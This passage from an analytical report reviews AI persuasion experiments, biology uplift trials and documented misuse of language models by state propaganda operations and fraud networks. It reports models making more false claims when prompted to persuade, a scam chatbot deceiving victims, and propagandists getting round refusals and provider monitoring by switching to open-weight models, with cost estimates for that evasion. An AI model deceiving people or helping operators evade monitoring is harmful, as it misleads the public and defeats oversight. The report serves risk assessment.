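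If the gains added up, prompting, selection and personal information would together make a commercial model about 3.4 points more persuasive. This elicitation gap is much smaller than the one that a better scaffold revealed in GPT-4 Turbo. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the best combination of everything they tried would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. But that combination includes the choice of model, so part of the 6.5-point difference comes from using a better model rather than from better elicitation.

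### The cost in accuracy

More persuasive conversations contained more false statements. In the most persuasive combination, the model made an estimated 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one. Asking the March 2025 version of GPT-4o for facts and evidence reduced the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%.

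The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Willingness to lie gave no measurable advantage here, though CSET had expected adversaries without ethical concerns to get more out of a model. This result comes from one model in one experiment, and an adversary may want people to believe a particular lie that no accurate claim could replace, such as a false report of a chemical attack.

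Whether inaccuracy hurts the adversary depends on the campaign. A troll farm with disposable accounts can ignore it, but an organisation that wants people to trust its website for years has more to lose when somebody checks the claims.

### Conversation instead of written messages

One task CSET did not test is conversation, which an adversary would have good reason to automate. A human propagandist can argue with only a few people at a time, which makes conversation too expensive for most mass campaigns. Chen and colleagues paid about five cents in computing costs for each chatbot conversation.

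Conversation also persuades people more than a written message from the same model. In the British experiments, a 200-word message by GPT-4o shifted opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it shifted them by 9.0. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 10.5. Both gains from conversation are larger than those from the best prompt or from automatic selection.

A study can therefore measure its chosen task very well and still miss a more dangerous one. If evaluators had tested only GPT-4.5's written messages, adding participants would have made their estimate of 6.9 points more precise, but it would not have revealed the further 3.6 points gained through conversation. Better prompts might have improved the messages, but they would not have shown what happens when the reader can object and the model can answer. A Good-Turing estimate would also have missed this, because none of the evaluators'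 probes would have been a conversation.

These figures can't show how much CSET underestimated GPT-3 by leaving out conversation. GPT-3 had trouble staying consistent in longer texts and might have contradicted itself after a few exchanges. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are far better at following an argument. As models improve, a study that leaves out the same tasks can underestimate them by more.

### Debate champions and fundraisers

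A state that already employs skilled persuaders might not bother with a chatbot that argues less well than they do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with such people. The preprint appeared in June 2026, and the researchers have since revised it to add a follow-up survey. Its four experiments cover 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people or AI models argued by text for positions on ten British policy questions. The people they were trying to persuade did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

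| Persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey participants | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Received the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| 87 of the best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | Three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
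| 43 of the same debaters | Eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI models | A prompt that asked for information | About 13 |

The debaters had good reason to try hard, since they chose the issues themselves and the most persuasive could win £1,000. The coaching tool then let them argue with the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. After using it, they improved by about one point, which may be due to chance.

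The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. An average debater took 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI replied with 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the same models to human length and speed, the AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive. The average number of checkable claims per AI conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Because the researchers changed length and speed together, their effects can't be separated, but the number of claims also predicted which groups of human persuaders did best.

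Evaluators who test a model only on short replies would therefore miss most of its advantage over skilled people. Their result would be about right for a platform where people read at most two sentences. The experiment's rules may also have exaggerated the AI's lead over real propagandists. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, whereas a professional operation could give its staff a library of prepared arguments.

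In the fourth experiment, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a company that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers had to work by text, which may have suited them less than speaking to people. People may also guard their savings much more carefully than a bonus they have just received.

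### Changing minds and getting people to act

Donations matter here because many adversaries want people to act. CSET's narrative wedging messages, for example, were meant to provoke action, but its survey measured only opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether a method that changes opinions also produces action. AI models tried to persuade British adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to open a separate website and enter their name and email address.

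In the second of two experiments, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Of the eight prompts, the one that asked for facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures. It added 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies. Asking people to plan when and how they would act, or to agree to a small step first, also got more signatures than facts about the issue.

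Across the conditions, the effect on opinions did not predict the effect on signatures. The correlation was 0.05 among 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 among eight in the second. With so few conditions, a moderate link is still possible. The stronger evidence that the two effects differ is that opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. A study that measured only opinions would record little effect on those supporters because they already agreed.

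An evaluator who chose the best prompt by measuring opinions would have understated the model's effect on signatures by 7.5 points. But even the weakest prompt had about two-thirds of the strongest prompt's effect, so choosing the wrong measure would have mattered more for comparing strategies than for roughly estimating the danger.

### People who can ignore the message

Nearly all these participants were paid. On a real website, most people never open the page, and anyone who dislikes the argument can close it. The same objection applies to CSET's survey. A persuasion experiment can therefore overstate a message's effect on the public, even when it understates how much a better prompt would help persuade an attentive reader.

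Some evidence suggests that participants engaged willingly with the conversations. In the British experiments of 2024 and 2025, they could leave after two turns and still be paid, but they stayed for an average of seven. Their new opinions also lasted longer than a wish to please the researchers would explain. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, more than half remained after five weeks.

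Much less of the effect remains after longer periods. In September 2026, the researchers who had run the debating experiments questioned 2,782 of their participants again, most of them about ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months. One conversation shortly before an election might still matter, but a campaign to change opinions for years would probably need repeated conversations with the same people. None of these studies measured the effect of repeated conversations.

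Reaching people is a bigger obstacle. The number of people a campaign persuades is roughly

N × r × e

where N is the number who see an invitation to talk, r is the share who accept, and e is the share of those whom the conversation persuades. Most experiments measure only e. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* is an essay that criticises this focus, because the number of people who see a message also determines its influence.

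Chen and colleagues estimated r with advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot about politics. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer, 73 (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages. The researchers assumed that the conversations had a lasting effect of five percentage points, which would mean about four people were persuaded. Doubling r would help a campaign as much as doubling e, and it may be easier to make an advertisement that gets twice as many people to talk than a chatbot that is twice as persuasive.

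Chen and colleagues estimated that, including recruitment, persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary video advertisements. This comparison depends heavily on how much of each method's experimental effect is assumed to carry over to the real world. The chatbot figures assume that all of it does, while the $100 figure assumes that advertisements keep only 1%, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts the researchers surveyed. With the experts' median estimate of 14%, advertisements would cost only about $7 per voter. Chatbots would then be more expensive, even if people recruited on Meta were as easy to persuade as paid survey participants, which the researchers' transcripts suggest they were not.

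The test of recruitment was itself a short capability study. Chen and colleagues spent a few hundred dollars on two advertising campaigns, while a dedicated adversary could try hundreds of advertisements and keep the ones that worked. They also warn that their test may overstate how easily an adversary could recruit people, since people tend to respond more readily to a university than to other organisations. But an adversary could pose as a university, or start conversations in places where people already argue about politics. Disclosing that the partner was an AI made no difference to persuasion in their first experiment, so a campaign might not need to hide it once a conversation had begun.

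An adversary who controls a popular chatbot would not have to recruit anyone, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics. For a company that runs one, or a government that can give the company orders, r could be far higher than 0.9%, and users could return often enough to renew an effect that fades.

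## Trials that compare people with and without a model

Persuasion experiments measure how a model's text affects readers. Someone might also use a model to learn a dangerous skill, in which case the important effect is on the user. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do at a task with a model than with their other resources alone. Most public uplift trials concern biology.

### How an uplift trial works

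Researchers recruit people who resemble the adversary they have in mind, usually novices, and randomly assign them to two groups. One group can use models and the internet, and the other can use only the internet. Both attempt the same tasks, and ideally the scorers do not know which group produced which work. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the groups' scores is probably due to the model.

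Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express the result as a ratio:

U = performance with the model / performance without it

If 10% of people succeed with a model and 5% without, U is 2. If only people with a model succeed, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues would treat this as a warning that the model has given people a new ability. They also recommend having the model do the tasks alone. If it does better alone than with its users, the users are getting less from it than they could. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

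The meaning of U depends on what the control group can use. The company Reflection had novices plan on paper how to reconstruct a virus, some with its model Beam and others with Kimi K3, an open-weight model. This comparison measures how much more Beam helps than a model people can already download, but not how much either model helps compared with the internet alone. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the trial was small, its result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

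These trials remove two limits of ordinary capability studies. Novices write the prompts, so the result does not depend on an expert tester's skill, and the control group shows what people can do without the model.

These trials could also understate how much a model would help a dedicated adversary. They end on a fixed date, and participants get only as much practice as the organisers allow. The participants are volunteers with much less at stake than somebody who has planned an attack for years. The result is usually an average, while the danger may come from the few people who use the model best. However, the tasks have to be harmless substitutes for the real ones, and if they are also easier, the trial may overstate how much the model helps.

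### The early studies and their size

In 2024, RAND published a study of the risk that AI would help people plan biological attacks, and OpenAI published one on biological threat creation. Both belong to a group of studies that mainly tested written planning and information searches. Early controlled studies found limited evidence that general-purpose models added much to what people could do with the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

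These findings are weak evidence about current models, partly because the models have improved so much. Many uplift studies have also been too small to rule out a large effect. Vaccaro and colleagues criticise work by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for problems including small samples and missing control groups. They argue that a trial should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold increase.

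The number of participants a trial needs depends heavily on the size of the effect it is meant to detect. Suppose 6.6% of people succeed without a model. By the standard formula, a trial with a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold increase needs about 50 people in each group, while one with the same chance of detecting a doubling needs about 470. A trial with ten participants could easily miss either increase.

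*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a small pilot, argues that uplift studies should describe in detail how a model changes people's behaviour instead of seeking statistical power. Such descriptions can explain why people failed, and later work on a larger trial shows how useful that is. But a regulator cannot learn from a description of a few people whether a model doubles the success rate.

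### Eight weeks in a laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. As one of the trial's researchers wrote for METR (2026), it was still unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work that would otherwise be impossible for them. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people around Boston. The organisation that ran the trial describes it as the largest and longest of its kind in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

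Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of practical experience in the relevant techniques. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that together imitate producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers told them the goals but not the methods. They had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked.

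The 77 people in the model group could use the internet and any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The developers had switched off their safety classifiers, the separate programs that block hazardous exchanges. The 76 people in the control group could use the internet without AI tools, and could read discussion forums but not post questions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

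The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the control group (6.6%) completed all three. This difference is far too small to suggest that the models hindered participants, and too few people succeeded to show whether the models helped.

On cell culture alone, 68.8% of participants succeeded with models and 55.3% without. If models made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favour would occur by chance 5.9% of the time, just above the usual limit of 5%. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. Hong and colleagues tested only for an improvement, which makes significance easier to reach than testing in both directions, and they did not adjust for testing several tasks. The result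 is suggestive, but a second trial would have to confirm it.

The models' effect was clearer in how far people got. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate than the group without models on 21 of them. People with models were more likely to start a task and to get past its early stages, even if they did not finish.

### What the interval can rule out

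Because so few people completed the core sequence, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks after the trial. They estimated that on a typical task of this kind, people with models would succeed about 1.4 times as often as people without. If their statistical model is right, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62, and an 85.5% chance that it is above 1.

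The interval makes a fivefold effect on a typical task very unlikely. The raw results are also evidence against a fivefold effect on the core sequence, which would have meant about 25 completions in the model group instead of four. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold effect in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

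However, the interval includes a doubling, no effect, and a reduction of about a quarter. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the much lower rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence.

The interval also applies only to people and conditions like those in the trial. It describes the average effect, so it cannot show how much the best user gained. It does not set an upper bound on what later models could do, or on what a trained biologist could do with the models tested. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

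The ratio can also be small because many people succeed at the task without a model. Over half of the control group succeeded at cell culture, so the ratio would have been only 1.8 even if everyone with a model had succeeded. A large ratio is possible only on tasks where people seldom succeed without help, and a trial of this size will have the fewest successes to count on those tasks.

Modest gains on single tasks could multiply over a long project. If three tasks were independent and a model made success at each 1.42 times as likely, success at all three would be 2.9 times as likely. Hong and colleagues found no sign of this in their combined analysis. Their estimate for the whole core sequence is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

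### Computer-based questions

A second trial, by the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and researchers from Oxford and Berkeley, had a much more alarming result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone (interval 2.63 to 6.87) on eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks that need only a computer.

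The 4.16 is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of about 3.5. That ratio is fairer to compare with Hong and colleagues' 1.4, which is also a ratio of success rates.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices averaged 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, and on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test they averaged 10.4% and 41.3%. Novices with models also beat experts without them on three of the four tests where Zhang and colleagues had experts' scores. Some of that lead may come from extra time, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on some of the same tests.

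Only ten participants, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, answered the written questions, completing about 200 over two months. They alternated between working with and without models, which reduces the effect of differences in ability but is not random assignment. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, did the programming and multi-step tasks, and most of them worked either only with models or only without them.

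The models did not help on Long-Form Virology, the longest task. People with a model scored 53.4% and people without one scored 58.2%, a difference that was not significant. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the scientific paper describing the underlying method, and they suspect this removed the models' advantage because nobody had to search for it. If they are right, much of the uplift elsewhere may have come from help with finding the right information. But only 15 people did this task, and the instructions mistakenly left out part of what the graders had planned to score.

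### Why the two trials differ

The two trials took place under quite different conditions.

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues, written questions | Zhang and colleagues, programming and multi-step tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 10 | 47 |
| Time allowed | 156 hours over eight weeks | 1.5 to 6 hours per question | 5 or 13 hours per task |
| Skill | Little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates | No science background in most cases | Technical background and some programming |
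| Training in using models | Four hours for everyone | None reported, though some had tested models before | None reported, though some had tested models before |
| Safeguards | Safety classifiers off | On | On |

Participants in both trials used o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so newer models do not explain the difference in uplift. Refusals do not explain it either, because the trial with fewer safeguards found less uplift. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of people with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. This figure is rough, because it comes from software that classified participants' notes, and anyone who did not mention a difficulty counted as having none. The same software recorded a model's refusal for 22% of people in the control condition, who were not supposed to be using models.

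The most obvious difference is that Hong and colleagues' participants had to do the work with their hands. Biologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for skill that comes from practice and is hard to put into words. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that they often needed to see how to do something. However, more than half of the control group taught themselves cell culture, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge.

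Written questions also leave out part of what a novice would have to do. An expert has already chosen the problem, described it in the correct technical terms and included the relevant facts. A novice whose experiment has failed must work out what went wrong well enough to ask about it, and then judge whether the answer makes sense. *ABC-Bench* (2026) makes the similar point that high scores on biology questions show expert knowledge but not the ability to carry out practical work with many steps. OpenAI's biology tests of gpt-oss have the same limitation.

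Written tests may also present neater evidence than a laboratory does. OpenAI made this criticism of earlier tests in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced its own set of 100 routine laboratory tasks. The earlier tests used charts and images chosen for scientific papers, while everyday work involves failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations. Professional researchers seem to face a similar gap. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* cites a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

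Automation could narrow this gap. In *ABC-Bench*, a model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot carried out successfully. An adversary with such a robot would need less manual skill, although someone would still have to obtain and maintain it. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial did not have to set up a laboratory or buy materials, so the trial left out obstacles that real novices would face.

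The gap also makes it harder to predict a new model's uplift from its test scores. Vaccaro and colleagues propose fitting a formula to do this, so that developers need fewer trials with people. The formula would have to be fitted to trials that measure real outcomes. If it were fitted only to results from written tasks, it could predict large gains where Hong and colleagues found small ones.

### Bad advice or clumsy hands

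A later analysis of the laboratory trial suggests that a lack of manual skill explains less of the result than it first seemed. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans worked with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND to compare the model group's conversations against its laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on the molecular cloning task, where participants had to choose materials and a method before doing anything by hand. Participants needed only a computer to make this choice, so the models should have been able to help.

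Of the 77 people in the model group, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having made the right request. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) completed the task, which made the practical work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several options, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, of whom 12 (41%) did.

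This is good evidence that incorrect advice contributed to the low uplift, but it does not prove that the people who received that advice would have succeeded with better advice. Those who chose correctly may have been more careful or able, and so more likely to succeed at the practical work too. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore describe 41% as an upper limit on the rate.

They also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts much better. A new trial might therefore find more uplift. That prediction needs a test with people, because novices who get correct advice on one step may still fail to follow it or to complete the next. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for its more capable models.

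### Evidence that people used the models poorly

Zhang and colleagues also tested the models alone, and the results are the clearest evidence that participants got less from the models than they could have. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices with models averaged 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the figures were 60.5% and 42.2%. An adversary who copied the best model's answers would have done much better than the average participant on both tests.

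The gap arose partly because participants had to choose among several models' answers without knowing the models' scores. About half expressed uncertainty when comparing the answers. Most tried to verify what the models told them, but a novice who can't judge an answer may reject a correct one. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Deferring would be a poor strategy in the cloning task, where many of the models' answers were wrong.

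People using models sometimes score higher than the models alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with models scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. However, a few participants noticed that some of the exam's questions were available in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data for that test early.

Participants in the laboratory trial varied widely in how much they used the models. One exchanged 1.4 million tokens over the eight weeks, while others exchanged almost none. Forty percent never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have shown what was going wrong. The trial's average includes all these people, so it probably understates how much someone who relied on the models every day could gain.

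Even so, Hong and colleagues found no significant link between tokens per session and success at cell culture. However, their interval included nearly a threefold increase in the odds of success, and people who are stuck may ask more questions, which would hide a benefit.

### Whether more time and practice would help

If dedicated adversaries gain more from a model because they have longer to work with it, the difference between the groups should grow during a trial. Zhang and colleagues gave participants written tests and asked for their best answer every 30 minutes. People with models kept improving on most tests, while the scores of people without them barely changed, so a shorter test would have found less uplift.

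The laboratory trial is harder to interpret because the control group also learned. People with models succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average, and in fewer attempts. Some of the models' benefit was therefore speed, and a longer trial gives the control group time to catch up.

The pass@k formula shows the effect of extra time if weeks replace attempts. Suppose that each week, among people who have not yet succeeded, 20% of those with a model succeed, compared with 15% of those without one. After one week, the ratio of success rates is 1.33. After eight weeks, 83% have succeeded with a model and 73% without, and the ratio is 1.14. On a harder task, where the weekly rates are 1.5% and 1%, the ratio starts at 1.5 and is almost the same after eight weeks. Extra time can therefore reduce the measured uplift on tasks that people would eventually manage alone, while leaving it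 nearly unchanged on the hardest ones.

On a hard task, models may also need more time to have a visible effect. People had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production, which left some of them little time for it. The model group was ahead at almost every step when the trial ended, and with more time it might have turned some of that progress into completed tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest longer trials for this reason, but the control group might also have completed more tasks, and the results cannot show which group would have gained more.

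The evidence on practice is weaker still. Participants with access to the models became less convinced between the second week and the eighth that the models were helping, though they should have found them more helpful if they had gradually learned to use them well. Over the same period, people in the control group became more convinced that a model would have helped them. The model group may have discovered real faults in the advice, which practice in writing prompts would not necessarily fix.

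Hong and colleagues think that using the models well may still require more skill than participants gained from four hours of training and their own experience. But both groups received the same training, so the trial could not measure what the training added. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend deliberately varying familiarity and training, along with tools and computing budget. For example, a trial could give one group with models four hours of instruction and another a month, but neither of the 2026 trials did this.

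Knowledge of biology may help people use models more than practice with models does. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training could gain more from models than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no significant evidence that prior biology experience changed the models' effect on cell culture, but nearly all their participants had very little experience. Their trial therefore can't show how much a model would help a group that already employs a trained biologist.

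## What adversaries have been observed to do

The volunteers in the uplift trials had little at stake, unlike people who run a propaganda outlet or break into companies for a living. CSET's results understate the danger mainly if real operators bring better prompts, private data or tasks that the researchers never tried. Records of real misuse give some evidence on all three.

### Reasons for and against adoption

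In 2023, before there was much real-world evidence, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and CSET asked in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* why propagandists might use language models. One good reason is to avoid detection. Investigators often catch an operation through its text, because people who run many fake accounts tend to paste the same message into all of them. A model can write a new version for each account.

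Longer texts have exposed operations too. Russian military intelligence ran a fake news site called Inside Syria Media Center, and its invented journalists began to plagiarise each other. An editor who had received one of their articles noticed and started to investigate. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, later hired real freelancers who did not know whom they were working for, but some looked into their employer and uncovered the operation. An operation with a language model would not need to plagiarise articles or hire freelancers to write them.

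There were also reasons to expect slow adoption. Somebody has to check an unreliable model's output, and people who can do this well may be scarce. If most propaganda consists of short posts competing for distracted readers, a model that writes good long articles adds little. Disapproval from other states might also deter governments, as it has with assassination and mercenaries. Ease of use may matter more than capability. For example, fake profile pictures became common in influence operations after websites let people without technical knowledge make them.

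### What a propagandist saves

Micah Musser, who worked on both CSET's study and the 2023 one, then wrote *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, which estimates the savings from having people review a language model's drafts instead of writing posts themselves.

| Quantity | Symbol | Range assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage of a propagandist | w | $1.41 to $9.53 |
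| Posts a person writes in an hour | L | 5 to 25 |
| How many times faster a person reviews a draft than writes a post | α | 2 to 10 |
| Computing cost of one draft | IC | $0.0006 to $0.024 |
| Share of drafts that are usable | p | Left open |

The wages and writing speeds come from job advertisements and press reports about Russian troll farms. The reviewing speeds come from studies of programmers, so they are a rougher guide. A post costs w/L if a person writes it. With a language model, the cost of a usable post is

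(w/(αL) + IC) / p

Suppose a propagandist earns $6 an hour and writes 15 posts an hour, so each post costs 40 cents. Reviewing a language model's draft is six times faster than writing a post, so each draft costs about 6.7 cents in labour and perhaps one cent in computing. If three-quarters of the drafts are usable, each usable post costs about 10 cents. If only one in ten is usable, each costs 77 cents, and writing by hand is cheaper. Reviewing drafts and writing by hand cost the same when about 19% of the drafts are usable.

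Across the full range of assumptions, Musser estimates that using a model breaks even on average when 25% of its drafts are usable, with a 95% interval from 12% to 51%. This partly answers the objection that selecting good outputs takes too much labour. If 75% of drafts were usable, a campaign of ten million posts would save about $3 million, with an interval from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

A company that monitors its model can close a propagandist's account, and Musser assumes the propagandist then loses between half an hour and two hours of work. If the propagandist's only alternative were human writers, the company would have to detect about 4% of outputs to make the propagandist give up its model. But the propagandist can also switch to an open-weight model. If that model is 90% as reliable as the monitored one, and both produce usable posts more than half the time, even ideal monitoring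 adds less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts.

CSET thought that foreign governments could almost certainly train a system like GPT-3 from scratch, but by Musser's estimates they would seldom have a reason to. A private model that cost $4.6 million to train, roughly the cost of GPT-3, would pay for itself only after about 410 million posts, because fine-tuning an existing open-weight model for $600 gives nearly the same benefit. Fine-tuning becomes cheaper than using an equally good monitored model after only about 130,000 posts.

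But propagandists do not always choose the cheapest method. By 2023, networks of Twitter accounts were posting ChatGPT's standard refusal message, apparently because their operators had copied its output without reading it. Musser leaves open whether propagandists look for the best tool or settle for one that is good enough. A department whose budget depends on its headcount may not even want to save labour.

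### A propaganda site before and after it adopted AI

CSET researchers had wondered whether adversaries would choose such tools, and by September 2023 at least one state-backed operation had. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines DCWeekly.org, a website that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. The site planted invented stories among a constant supply of ordinary news. One invented story was that President Zelensky of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media.

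Until 20 September 2023, the operators copied their ordinary news almost word for word from a few outside sites. They then began using a model to rewrite articles, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. Wack and colleagues could date the change because the wording became original and the site sometimes published the model's notes by mistake, including one about the article's cynical tone towards the US government and NATO.

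Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busier earlier months, and they covered a wider range of topics. The researchers then tested twenty articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the change and ten from after, on 880 American adults. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could be due to chance. Readers found the site about equally credible in both periods.

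The operators managed this without much apparent skill. They published the model's notes, so they were not checking its output closely, and rewriting news from a new point of view was already one of CSET's six tasks. However, the notes also show that the model scored source articles for importance, probably to help the operators choose which ones to rewrite. CSET had not tested GPT-3 on selecting news, so this is a real example of an untested task. The study of the operation can't separate the effect of this selection from the effect of faster writing.

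The figure of 2.4 measures only output. Wack and colleagues do not report how many people read the articles, most of which probably served to make the site look genuine. They also cannot rule out that the operation changed in other ways at the same time. Still, the case is relevant to The Next Web's argument that troll farms can collect ready-made text for almost nothing. DCWeekly's operators had been doing that for months before they switched to rewriting articles with a model, which let them use mainstream sources that did not already share their slant.

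Some people who make propaganda with AI don't try to hide that they used it. *Generative Propaganda*, an interview study with the same title as Wack and colleagues' article, covers Taiwan and India. The Indian influencers, consultants and advertisers in the study wanted to persuade people rather than deceive them, and often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks. Testing whether readers can tell a model's text from a person's would be a poor measure of how useful the model is to these propagandists.

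### A refused plan and privately run models

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a much larger organisation. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who is now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI found matching posts online, which its own models did not appear to have produced. The refusal seems to have hindered the operators little, as Musser's calculation would predict when they have other models to use.

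The user's other reports described 300 operators in one province, similar teams elsewhere and thousands of accounts. Teams used AI to monitor and profile people, translate and write. They also experimented with running the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own computers. OpenAI could not confirm these claims, and officials reporting to superiors have reason to exaggerate.

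If the reports are roughly accurate, this operation had far more staff than CSET and used models for tasks that CSET never tested. The user suggested that operators had sent platforms false complaints about dissidents, sometimes with AI-generated screenshots as evidence. A persuasion survey would not measure how useful such a screenshot is, because the screenshot only has to convince a moderator or an automated system. Nothing in OpenAI's account indicates that the teams trained a model on their own records, so the case is little evidence about private data.

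The campaign against Takaichi reached almost nobody. The YouTube videos that OpenAI found had single-digit views, and the most popular meme on the art-sharing site Pixiv had 108. According to the user, platforms removed nearly 200 of the operation's accounts within days. OpenAI probably found only part of the campaign, but judging by the user's figure, the operation had serious trouble keeping accounts open.

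### Fraudsters who automate conversation

The clearest example of adversaries using a model for an untested task comes from fraud. OpenAI banned a network, very likely based in Cambodia, that used a fake dating service to cheat young men in Indonesia. The network used ChatGPT to write advertisements and paid social media platforms to show them to men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men on to Telegram. There, people using ChatGPT, along with automated software, pressed the victims for increasingly large payments.

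None of CSET's tasks involved a conversation. The fraudsters also used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and to write daily reports estimating how much they could take from each victim. Judging by the messages they pasted into ChatGPT, they may have been talking to hundreds of people at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify either figure.

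Even here, OpenAI thinks the targeted advertising was a key reason people responded. The network paid to reach its victims, then used the model to handle more of them than its staff could have managed alone. Neither an evaluation of the chatbot's messages nor a count of the advertisement's viewers would capture both the effect of the advertising and the labour the chatbot saved.

### Which texts found readers

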